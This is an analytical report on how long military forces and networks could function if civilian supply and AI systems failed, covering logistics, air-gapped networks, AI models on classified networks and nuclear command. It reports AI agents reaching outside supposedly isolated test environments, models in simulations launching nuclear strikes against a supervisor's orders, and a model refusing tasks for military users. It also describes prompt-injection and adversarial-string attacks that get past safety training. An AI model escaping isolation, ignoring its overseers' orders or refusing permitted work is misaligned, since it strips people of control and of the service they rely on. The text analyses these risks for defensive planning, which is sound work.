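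Complicated equipment also makes the military dependent on manufacturers. F-35 mechanics order parts and plan repairs through software that Lockheed Martin developed, and the services have never owned all the technical data needed to support the aircraft alone. If crews lost contact with the company's engineers and servers, they could keep flying and make the repairs they already knew how to do, but repairs that depend on the manufacturer would begin to accumulate.

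Ordering software creates a similar dependence in ordinary supply. Reed's command is building a system for military transport bookings and payments that will serve more than 100,000 users, with full service due by fiscal year 2030. Its designers have identified ways to cut manual tasks by 95%. In an outage, staff might then have the trucks, fuel and spare parts but little practice in coordinating them by telephone and paper.

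The command is also moving from a "pull" system, in which units ask for supplies, to a "push" system that predicts what they need and sends it first. It uses AI models in its fuel mission, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Iran war was prompting it to refine its joint logistics operations further. In a push system, a bad forecast can send a convoy to the wrong place, a risk that a pull system avoids because deliveries follow units' requests. Letting units continue to make requests is a simple safeguard, provided that depot staff still read them.

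### Why submarines last longest

A ballistic missile submarine comes closer to self-sufficiency than any other large weapon. Its reactor runs for decades on one load of fuel, and the US Navy finished the last planned refuelling of its 14 Ohio-class boats in 2023. The reactor also powers the equipment that distils fresh water from the sea and splits water to make oxygen, so a boat on patrol needs no tanker, port or electrical grid.

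An Ohio-class submarine carries about 90 days of food, and a normal patrol lasts about 77 days. If civilian supply stopped and submarines had left port at evenly spaced intervals, those at sea would have between 13 and 90 days of food left, or about 52 on average. Cutting rations by a third would stretch the average to about 77 days. With preparation, submarines can patrol for much longer. The USS *Pennsylvania* completed a 140-day patrol in 2014, and British missile submarines have reportedly spent more than 200 days at sea in recent years, largely because too few others were fit to relieve them.

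The British patrols also show that, even with enough food, a submarine that stays out too long returns with a tired crew and deferred repairs, and its next patrol starts late. American boats normally spend about five weeks in port between patrols, while shore staff repair equipment and the second of two crews takes over. The shore staff include many civilians, and some of the parts come from single suppliers.

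Food is a much easier problem than repair. A missile submarine's crew of about 155 eats roughly as much in 90 days as a division of 14,000 soldiers eats in one. A government that could protect two naval bases and a few warehouses could feed its missile submarines for years. The boats could then operate only as long as shipyard workers could keep them safe to dive, which is probably many months, though the Navy publishes nothing that would allow a good estimate.

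A nuclear-powered aircraft carrier still depends on fuel deliveries, because its aircraft burn ordinary jet fuel and its escorts burn diesel or a similar fuel. Without supply ships, the aircraft and escorts would soon run out, and the carrier could still sail but do little else.

### Why bombers are weaker

A lack of fuel would not stop bombers from flying a single nuclear mission. Filling all 76 of the Air Force's B-52s once would take about 3.5 million gallons, or 1.4% of Red Hill's former capacity. Their bases can store that much, so they would not need a resupply. A bomber waiting on the ground with a crew nearby uses almost no fuel.

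A B-2 bomber can fly about 11,000 kilometres without refuelling, but the round trip from its base in Missouri to Moscow is about 17,000, so it has to meet a tanker aircraft on the way unless its crew plans to land elsewhere or not to return. The B-52 flies farther and can launch cruise missiles from a distance, but it still needs tankers for most such missions.

Tanker aircraft need their own bases, fuel, parts and people. Congress requires the Air Force to keep at least 466 tankers, and Reed warned that the old KC-135, still a large part of the fleet, cannot keep up with demand. In March 2026 the Air Force was still working to certify its replacement, the KC-46, for nuclear operations. More than 60% of American refuelling capability comes from the reserves and the National Guard, many of whose members have civilian jobs and live off base. In a civilian collapse, commanders would have to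 reach these members without the telephone, and the members would have to be willing to leave their families.

Bombers waiting on the ground can therefore probably fly one mission. Keeping some in the air at all times, as the Air Force did during part of the Cold War, would wear out crews and engines and use up tanker hours within weeks.

### Which input runs out first

The table ranks forces from shortest endurance to longest. It assumes that outside supply stops on the first day, that each force keeps working at a wartime pace, and that nobody attacks its stocks. The times are rough estimates from the figures above and from ordinary American equipment and planning practice.

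| Force | First shortage | Rough endurance | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured brigade on the move | Fuel | About 3 days on what it carries | Ammunition and spare parts |
| Destroyer at 20 knots | Fuel | About 9 days | Food and parts |
| Aircraft at distant Pacific bases | Delivered jet fuel | Days to a few weeks | Munitions and parts |
| Bombers on repeated missions | Tanker aircraft and crews | Probably weeks | Engines and other parts |
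| Land-based missiles | Generator fuel at launch centres | Up to 6 weeks | Generator repairs |
| Missile submarine at sea | Food | Up to 90 days from leaving port | Repair in port |

A large army overseas would run short of fuel within days of its last delivery, but supplies already at sea or in local depots could keep deliveries going for some weeks. After that, the army would depend on merchant ships and relief crews that the military does not control.

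The order changes if a force does less. A brigade that parks its tanks and guards a town with a few trucks might make three days' fuel last a month, and food would probably run short first. A destroyer anchored as a radar and air-defence post burns much less fuel than one at sea, though its generators still need some. Submarines gain little from doing less, because the crew eats the same amount whether the boat moves or not.

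## Networks separated from the internet

A missile submarine with 90 days of food still needs computers to navigate, and a fuel depot with full tanks still needs them to track its stock. Armed forces keep their most sensitive computers separate from the internet, partly to protect secrets and partly to stop outsiders from interfering. The more complete this separation is, the more it would help against civilian AI systems that had turned on their operators, but people use the term "air gap" loosely.

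### What people call an air gap

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between one computer system and another. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the US government's classified systems, adds in its glossary that data may cross an air gap only by hand, under human control (CNSS 2015). Someone can therefore carry a disc between two unconnected computers without breaking the air gap, but a machine that automatically forwards files between them would break it.

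The same glossary also uses "air gap" more loosely, to mean the point at which a responsible person reviews what leaves a system. NIST's *logical perimeter* reproduces this use. Companies use the term even more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside physical ones, although a logical gap usually consists of software settings on machines that share a network. It therefore helps to know which machines are connected, and how, before relying on a claim that a military network is air-gapped.

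The strictest form of separation is a computer with no link to any other. Staff bring in data by copying it to a removable device and carrying it to the computer, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. Older nuclear command equipment, which used fixed point-to-point circuits, came close to this level of isolation.

A one-way link allows data to flow in or out, but not both. The usual device is a *data diode*, which physically enforces the direction, according to *Applications of Data Diodes in National Defense Environments*, a page by OPSWAT, which sells such devices. In a typical design, a light source on one side shines along an optical fibre to a sensor on the other, and nothing on the sensor's side can send light back. The receiving computer cannot confirm that a file arrived, so the sender usually adds extra copies or error-correcting data. Similarly, a submarine crew listening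 to a very low frequency broadcast cannot use that link to confirm receipt.

A diode's direction determines what it protects against. One pointing into a secret network prevents leaks but still admits harmful files. If a diode points out of a generator's control system, engineers elsewhere can read the generator's temperature but cannot send commands back through it.

Most classified military data travels over encrypted networks that share cables with other traffic. A device at the edge of each base scrambles everything that leaves, and a matching device at the far end unscrambles it. The telephone company carrying the data can see that it is moving but cannot read it or, if the encryption works, insert false messages, though an outage on the company's network can still cut the connection.

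### The secret and top-secret networks

SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, and JWICS, its network for top-secret intelligence, both work in this last way. Under Department of Defense (2018) rules, the Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS on the Defense Information Systems Network (DISN), the Pentagon's main long-distance network, and the National Security Agency certifies the encryption and produces the keys. ExecutiveGov reported that DISA, the agency in charge of the DISN, had turned SIPRNet into a virtual network, defined by encryption and software settings rather than separate cables.

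Federal agencies, allied forces and defence contractors can also connect to SIPRNet. The Department of Defense expects inspectors to report contractors whose connections break the rules. DISA scans the network for weaknesses, remotely and on site, and must close connections that have been inactive for more than six months. An emergency backup link would look inactive most of the time, so DISA must consider whether a link supports continuity of operations before closing it.

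Staff often need to move data between networks with different secrecy levels. They use a *cross-domain solution*, a controlled gateway that can work manually or automatically (NIST, *cross domain solution*). If the gateway is automatic, the two networks have no air gap between them under the CNSS definition, however strict the gateway is.

The shared cables are the main weakness in a civilian collapse. DISA's *Look Book* (2023) describes a network with more than 100,000 miles of land and undersea fibre, several thousand leased circuits and 355 points where users connect. In a sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2023), the telephone company Lumen called itself the network backbone for US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for any war with China. It was also installing military links between the United States and Britain over one of Google's undersea cables. The backbone claim is marketing,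 but there is little reason to doubt that Lumen carries a lot of military traffic.

Pentagon policy is to use the DISN between bases wherever it is available, so unclassified, secret and top-secret traffic may all stop when the same line fails. Long fibre lines need powered amplifiers, roughly one every 80 kilometres. A 2,000-kilometre line therefore has about 25. If each had a 98% chance of still having power a week into a blackout (an invented figure), the chance that the whole line worked would be

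0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%.

The DISN can send traffic another way round, but the alternative route may cross the same blacked-out region.

Encryption also depends on keys that normally expire on a schedule, so over several months staff would need a stock of future keys, a way to deliver new ones, or permission to keep using old ones. The public rules do not give the size of any such stock.

Russia appears to have a similar arrangement. In 2016 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Russian armed forces had a closed data network, separate from the internet, that ran partly on lines leased from the state-controlled telephone company Rostelecom.

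### How an update gets in

Separated networks run a great deal of commercial software, which needs repairs. Suppose a company finds a flaw in a program that the military uses on a secret network. Its programmers write an update and sign it digitally. A military administrator downloads the file on a computer that does have internet access, and then the file goes through roughly four steps:

| Step | What staff do | What rests on civilian suppliers |
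|---|---|---|
| Approval | Check the signature and decide whether to accept the risk | The update itself, and the account of what it changes |
| Scanning | Look for known malicious code and forbidden types of file | Scanners and lists of known threats |
| Transfer | Carry the file across on a disc or send it through a gateway | The discs and much of the gateway equipment |
| Installation | Try the update on a few machines, then install it widely | Contract staff, and help if something breaks |

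Approval is a judgement by a named official. The CNSS glossary describes authorising a system as explicitly accepting the risk that remains after the security measures. A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the file was safe when it was signed. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had planted malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed them. Several US government agencies had installed the updates.

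Scanning has a similar limit. A gateway filter checks whether data meets a preset policy, according to NIST's *cross domain solution (CDS) filtering*. It can reject a forbidden file type or code already identified as malicious, but it cannot generally tell whether a new, apparently legitimate program will do harm under some unusual condition.

Updates take longer to install than on an ordinary office network. Isolated systems do not update themselves over the internet, according to NordVPN's *air gap*, so administrators have to update them. On a large network, they may distribute the update from a central server once it is inside. Careful administrators keep the old version in case they need to restore it.

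Much of the network engineering is also contract work. DefenseScoop's *DISA seeks industry input on CommandNet migration following GAO protest* (2026) reported that DISA had planned to award a network migration project to Leidos without a competition. After a rival, General Dynamics Information Technology, protested, DISA asked other companies what they could offer. Such a delay matters little in peacetime, but in a collapse the Pentagon could not replace a missing contractor through a public solicitation.

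If its suppliers disappeared, a separated network would keep running at first, and an administrator could reinstall old versions of its software from stored copies. Over the following months, some licences and security certificates would expire, replacing broken equipment would use up the spares, and no outside supplier would fix newly discovered flaws. Unfixed flaws would be much more serious if a hostile system were searching for a way in than if the civilian economy had simply stopped working.

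### What separation stops

Separation works best against live remote control. An attacker who wants to try something on a network, see the result and try again needs a connection that carries commands in and results out. Without one, the attacker has to prepare everything beforehand and hope that it works. This would be a real obstacle to a civilian AI system that had learnt to manipulate connected machines by trial and error.

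The delay in importing software also gives some protection from vendors' mistakes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty security update of July 2024 after 78 minutes, so administrators who imported updates once a week would probably never have imported it. The same delay leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer. Which risk is greater depends on whether anyone can exploit those flaws, and separation makes that less likely.

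A separated network can also keep working when commercial cloud services fail, provided that its computing and identity checks run on its own machines. If staff log in through a server in a commercial data centre, the network still depends on civilian infrastructure, even if it is officially separate.

Separating a network from the internet does not remove flaws already present in a product when it arrives. In 2008 BAE Systems finished fitting the Royal Navy's submarines with a command system based on Microsoft Windows. A submerged submarine has no internet connection, but it still carries any fault in the original software.

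Imported data is another way in, and the risk grows with use. If staff bring in n files a year, and each has an independent chance p of being harmful and passing every check, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 100,000, again an invented figure, the chance is about 10% with 10,000 files a year and about 86% with 200,000. A missile crew's terminal that accepts only short messages in a fixed format can stay near the bottom of this range, but an intelligence network cannot, because its analysts constantly need new images, maps and reports from outside.

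People with legitimate access can move information across the separation whenever they choose. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined a less deliberate case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, around the time of American air strikes in Yemen. Hegseth confirmed that he had sent a message containing operational information. Investigators received only a partial record because Signal had automatically deleted some messages. The main worry at the time was secrecy, but leaders who are used to running operations on a civilian app may also be slow and clumsy on the secure system when the app stops working.

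### agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008, in one of the two best-known breaches of separated networks, a worm later named agent.btz spread through both unclassified and classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote two years later that it had begun with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and he blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Outsiders do not know whether the worm sent any secrets out. Removing it took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for over a year. The military's networks kept working throughout, so the military did not lose capability even though the separation had failed.

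Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and physically damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, but outsiders can't be sure how many of them Stuxnet had broken. Press reports attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither has confirmed this.

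Stuxnet's makers could not control it from outside once it was in the plant, so they had to build their instructions into it. That took detailed knowledge of the target and probably years of work by a well-funded team. The air gap made the attack much more expensive but did not prevent it. Software that could work out its own next step once inside would need less preparation, which is partly why AI models on separated networks are a distinct problem.

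Some networks thought to be separate from the internet never were. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. A network diagram is therefore weak evidence of separation until someone has tried to get out of the network as well as into it.

### Who checks nuclear command

The DISN and SIPRNet serve the whole military, but NC3, the nuclear command system, has its own checks. Congress requires the yearly cyber assessment and in 2021 also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the missile-warning system, according to the Congressional Research Service. The review was meant partly to prevent a cyberattack from leading to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use, so it covered negative as well as positive control.

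The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), announced on 12 January, is to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems. No findings appear to be public yet, and they may never be. The office's earlier *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) is classified and has no redacted version.

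Outsiders therefore know that officials are looking for weaknesses but not what they have found. The closest public evidence concerns other military sites. In May 2026, as MeriTalk reported, the inspector general found that the Air Force had made progress on cyber weaknesses at its critical infrastructure sites but had left some high-risk ones unresolved because of staff shortages and poor communication. There is no obvious reason nuclear systems would be immune to such ordinary problems, though they presumably get more money and attention.

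### Is old equipment safer?

Until 2019, one of the systems that carried orders to American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. GAO had reported in 2016 that the system ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and that spare parts were hard to find. Its defenders thought its age was an advantage. An Air Force officer responsible for it told the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2019 that nobody could hack a system that had no internet address.

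This claim is too strong, as Stuxnet shows, but it is partly right. The old system did only a few things, so engineers could in principle understand all of it. It also had little in common with commercial computers, so a flaw that disabled half the world's office machines would probably not have affected it. A new isolated computer running ordinary software lacks this protection against common-cause failure.

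One argument against old equipment is that it is hard to repair. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade of NC3 to the 1980s. They call much of it "antiquated" and think this raises questions about its reliability. The 2010 outage in Wyoming began with a faulty circuit board, not an attack. When the manufacturer of such a board has gone out of business, a base depends on its spares and on a few technicians who may be close to retirement.

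Old equipment can also be hard to inspect. Modern monitoring tools often do not work with it, and the people who knew its undocumented connections may have left. In 2017, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and prominent critic of nuclear command, described a gap that the Pentagon had discovered in the 1990s. Officials had told him that outsiders could have taken control of a Navy radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would verify an unexpected order through a second source. If Blair's account is right, people had trusted the isolation of an important nuclear link for years without checking it properly.

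However, new equipment may be no easier to inspect. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which produces American nuclear warheads, has been putting more digital systems into weapons and the machines that make them. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports GAO's finding that the NNSA was still trying to list which of these systems might be vulnerable. Cortino and Murphy want designers to build security into the new nuclear networks, starting with the chips, which would be much easier than adding it later.

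The better choice depends on the expected failure. In a civilian collapse lasting months, with no attack on the network, parts and technicians matter most, so equipment that the military can still repair is safer. Against a hostile AI system good at finding flaws in commercial software, the unusual old machine is safer, though its obscurity probably protects it less than it did against human intruders, because such a system can read old manuals and machine code quickly. Much of the old machine's benefit comes from isolation and simplicity, which engineers could also build into new equipment. It would also be sensible to keep at least one route to the nuclear forces that shares no software with the others, even if it can carry only short messages and costs more to maintain.

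## AI models inside military networks

Large language models are the newest commercial software on separated military networks. They are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. A language model on a secret network may be nearly identical to one that a bank or a port uses, so both could fail in the same way at the same time.

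### How a model runs without the internet

A question to a commercial model normally travels to the vendor's data centre, which sends back the answer. The model is mostly a large file of numbers called *weights*, which the vendor sets during training. Anyone with this file, suitable chips and the software to run it can use the model without contacting the vendor. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a one-terabyte portable disk.

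Staff bring the model's weights into a closed network by the same route as other software and load them onto its servers. They usually add a search program, which finds local documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model. The weights stay the same, so the model does not retain what it reads. When the vendor finishes a better version, staff import it, test it and replace the old one. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, and a Microsoft executive told Bloomberg that the model could read files there but not learn from them.

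An AI model installed on a military network keeps working if the vendor's public service stops or the vendor goes out of business, but it needs electricity. A server with eight modern AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, which would take a diesel generator about 17 to 25 gallons of fuel a day, not counting cooling. A command post could spare that much fuel. A 20-megawatt data centre would burn about 33,600 gallons a day, more than a one-megawatt site needs for two weeks. The servers may also need a cloud company's technicians, even if the network has no outside link.

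A model copied onto a secret network keeps its flaws, including any tendency to invent facts or obey instructions that someone has hidden in a document. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. They add that methods for working out what a model's internal numbers mean are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence. Checking a model before importing it therefore mostly means trying it on examples, which can miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

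The damage a faulty model can do depends on what staff let it control. If it only writes text, the reader has a chance to notice a mistake. An *agent*, a model that takes several steps by itself using other programs, might delete files or send messages before anyone checks. On a separated network, a faulty agent would already be inside, using permissions that staff had given it.

### What the Pentagon has deployed

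The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon launched in December 2025. The Pentagon reported that over 1.3 million people had used it within five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. The prompts average between about 15 and 70 per person, or at most about three a week, so the average user could probably manage without the platform.

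On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover computing environments that the Pentagon labels Impact Level 6 (IL6), for secret data, and Impact Level 7 (IL7), for more highly restricted data.

The companies have agreements, but their models may not yet be deployed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, according to a spokesperson. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* noted that it was unclear which of them already had full authorisation. The department did not say when the models would be available and described their uses only in broad terms, such as combining data and supporting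 decisions.

Claude, a model made by Anthropic, was already on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit from the software company Palantir. Scale AI, another supplier, builds tools that help staff use models on military data. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the potential value of its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, according to the company's blog post *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). The $500 million is a ceiling on orders, so the Pentagon may spend less. Scale also works on Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning, and on the Golden Dome missile defence system, according to *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026).

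Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence gave Google a £400 million contract for an isolated cloud. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. If rival armies build on the same model, their systems could share its flaws.

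### Nuclear command and the E-4C contract

Public sources do not show how far AI has been adopted in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help his staff make decisions but must never make the decisions for them. His description could fit anything from a program that predicts when a part will break to one that summarises warnings for the president.

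Fujimoto and Benz point to a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services. AI is supposed to sort the incoming information, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If the Pentagon carries this out, AI could influence what nuclear commanders see even if it has no role in ordering a launch. But progress appears slow, since in 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments and measure results.

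Company announcements are even vaguer. BAE Systems (2026) announced that it and Scale AI aimed to build AI agents into combat vehicles and "deterrence programs". Those programs may well include nuclear forces, since BAE does engineering work on America's land-based missiles, but BAE did not name any specific system in the announcement.

The clearest link between AI agents and nuclear command is a contract for the E-4C, the future flying headquarters. In February 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Scale AI $32,247,194 for "agentic" AI for the programme, according to BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, a page that draws on the federal contracts database. InternetUA's *США додали $12 млн на ШІ для нового «літака Судного дня»* (2026) reported that the Air Force later added $12.1 million, bringing the total to $44.3 million, and that the work is due to run until 5 November 2027.

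The Air Force has not disclosed what the agents are for. The Polish technology site GeekWeek suggested that they might sort messages or prepare options for staff, but noted that outsiders don't know whether they would run on the aircraft or on the ground. The contract comes from a research laboratory and ends years before the E-4C is likely to enter service, so it probably pays for a prototype, and the final aircraft may carry something quite different or no agents.

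### How long it takes to remove a model

In 2026 the Pentagon had to find out how quickly it could replace Claude, an AI model it was already using. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted to keep contractual limits on its military use, mainly to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign firms, and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

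The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might refuse its requests. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Anthropic denied that it was a security risk. It argued that the law required malice, which Hegseth had not found, and that the government was violating its right to free speech.

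The courts split, partly because they were applying different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel order under a procurement law that, in the majority's view, does not require hostile intent. Anthropic has challenged that decision.

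President Trump set a six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's models, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was "pretty confident" of meeting it without major disruption. But in May, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that military users had been slow to give up Claude, which many people across the government considered better than its competitors. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the ban. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities as 30 September, 211 days after Hegseth's decision.

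An administrator can switch off a model in minutes. Replacing it takes longer because staff have to authorise another model, rebuild their work around it and persuade people to use it. In this case, a lawsuit was also under way. The Pentagon could probably move faster in an emergency, but conditions here were easy, with the power on, the old copy still available and eight other companies willing to help. In a civilian collapse, staff could count only on a replacement that someone had already installed and tested.

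The dispute also clarified how much control a vendor has over an installed copy. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The claim would have helped the government's case, so dropping it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic could not manipulate the copy. The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same reasoning applies to every other vendor. Training can leave a model with behaviour that the customer did not ask for and may not discover until an unusual task triggers it.

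### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose that a military system and a civilian one each fail with probability p over some period, and that a share β of those failures is common to both. The chance that both fail is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. The table uses illustrative values for β and for p, which is set to 0.01.

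| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 30 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

Even if only 1% of failures are shared, the risk of losing both systems is double what it would be if they failed independently. Making each system more reliable also helps less when failures are shared. Cutting each system's failure probability, p, from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the chance of a double failure a hundredfold if the systems are independent, but only about tenfold if 30% of failures are shared (β = 0.3).

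Nobody has measured β for military and civilian AI. For two copies of the same weights, β could be close to 1 for faults in the weights, provided both copies encounter the conditions that trigger them. It would be much lower for faults in the servers or local data.

The formula treats failures as accidents. An attacker could test text on the public version of a model until some of it caused a failure, then hide that text in a document that military staff were likely to import. The network's separation would not prevent this, because the attacker would do the testing outside it.

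### Different tasks

The military and civilian copies do different work, which is one reason to expect a low β. A fault in how a model schedules port cranes may never appear when an officer uses the same model to draft a briefing. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that a lot of the military work involves printing briefing papers, filling in forms and formatting talking points. These tasks are also unlikely to matter in the first weeks of a collapse, since a submarine, for example, can stay on patrol without them.

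This protection is weaker for faults that do not depend on the task. If a model misread dates after a certain day, or handled any mention of a new crisis badly, a port and a headquarters could both have trouble in the same week. The Pentagon also wants AI in intelligence and warfighting as well as office work. If the same model helps choose targets, plan fuel deliveries and summarise warnings, one fault could affect several military tasks even if the civilian economy ran normally.

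### Several vendors

Michael told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible" and that the new agreements would give the Pentagon several suppliers. If one company withdrew or one model stopped working, staff could turn to another. Kahn adds that users who compare several models will learn sooner that the answers differ.

But the eight companies are not eight independent sources of models. Michael counts Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Nvidia backs Reflection, and many models from different vendors run on Nvidia's chips. Developers also train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods.

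Tests suggest that models from different companies share some weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues created strings of text that got past the safety training of openly available models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked in about two-thirds of attempts on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. A second vendor could therefore provide almost no protection against such an attack or a great deal, depending on the vendor.

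Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments closer to military use. In a 2024 study, five models acted as the leaders of countries in a simulated world, and all five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including launching nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to. Because these were role-playing exercises and developers have since replaced most of the models, the studies are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real headquarters. They are better evidence that switching vendors does not necessarily remove a bad tendency.

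More vendors can even increase the risk if the worry is a model that acts against its operators. A spare model is useful when another one stops, but each model with access to the network is also one more that could do harm. If eight models each had an independent 1% chance of causing serious damage (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%.

Keeping the spare models installed but switched off would avoid most of this extra risk. Staff would still need to start them occasionally to check that they work.

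### Going back to manual work

If all the models failed, or commanders no longer trusted them, staff could do the work themselves. This is probably the strongest protection at present. GenAI.mil is less than a year old, so most of its users did the same jobs without it in 2025 and presumably still remember how.

That will change as experienced people leave and new ones learn the job with AI. Kahn wants the Pentagon to train its staff against *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on machines. People with this bias may not notice that a model has gone wrong, and so would have no reason to start working by hand.

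Losing AI could also slow work down. The department claims that AI is cutting many tasks from months to days. If a task that takes three days with AI would take 90 without it, a team that had to go back to manual work could finish only one-thirtieth as much. It would have to drop nearly everything else to keep its most important tasks going, and it would need to have chosen those tasks in advance.

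A headquarters could use an exercise modeled on black start exercises to test how well it works without its AI models. It could switch the models off for a week while planning a deployment, then count how many orders went out late or wrong. Like a generator test, the exercise would be most informative if it ran long enough to expose problems that build up over time, such as a backlog of unfinished work.

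## Who gives the orders when links fail

A headquarters that can manage without its AI models still needs someone with the authority to command it. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea, including the link to the briefcase from which he could have authorised a nuclear launch. For about three days, Gorbachev was still the lawful commander of the Soviet arsenal but could not reach it, even though its radars, missiles and launch crews had power, fuel and communications and kept working normally. Two other officials had similar briefcases, and one of them, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov, was among the plotters. The heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy reportedly agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters.

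A system can also keep running with nobody in command if its designers let it act after it loses contact with people. States have worried about both problems since long before AI and have dealt with them in different ways.

### Positive and negative control

Strengthening negative control can weaken positive control. A lock or a second signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it can also block a valid order.

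To illustrate the size of the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each person in the chain fails to act on a valid order 5% of the time, because they are dead, cut off or unwilling, and acts on a false order 0.1% of the time.

| Who can launch | Valid order fails | False order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two people | 0.25% | 1 in 500 |
| Two people together | 9.75% | 1 in 1 million |
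| Two-person crews at any two of five sites | 0.04% | 1 in 100 billion |

Requiring two people instead of one makes a false launch a thousand times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. The last row does better on both counts because it uses ten people at five sites. Minuteman missiles have a similar arrangement, in which two officers in a launch centre must act together and a launch normally needs two of a squadron's five centres.

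These results assume that errors are independent. A forged order good enough to fool one crew would probably fool all five, so the real risk would be close to the chance of a good forgery. The scheme also needs surviving crews. According to published descriptions of Minuteman, a single centre's vote can take effect after a delay if no other centre cancels it. This preserves positive control when most centres are gone, but it also leaves fewer people to veto a mistake.

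Positive control is easier to measure than negative control. Hayes notes that Strategic Command puts a reliability figure on its command procedures. It can check that figure by sending practice orders. The evidence for negative control is mostly that no unauthorised nuclear explosion has occurred anywhere in the 81 years since 1945. If an event has not occurred in n years, a constant yearly risk of up to about 3/n is consistent with the record at the 95% level, so on this evidence alone the risk could be as high as 3.7% a year. It is presumably much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from the safeguards.

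### Safeguards from the president to the weapon

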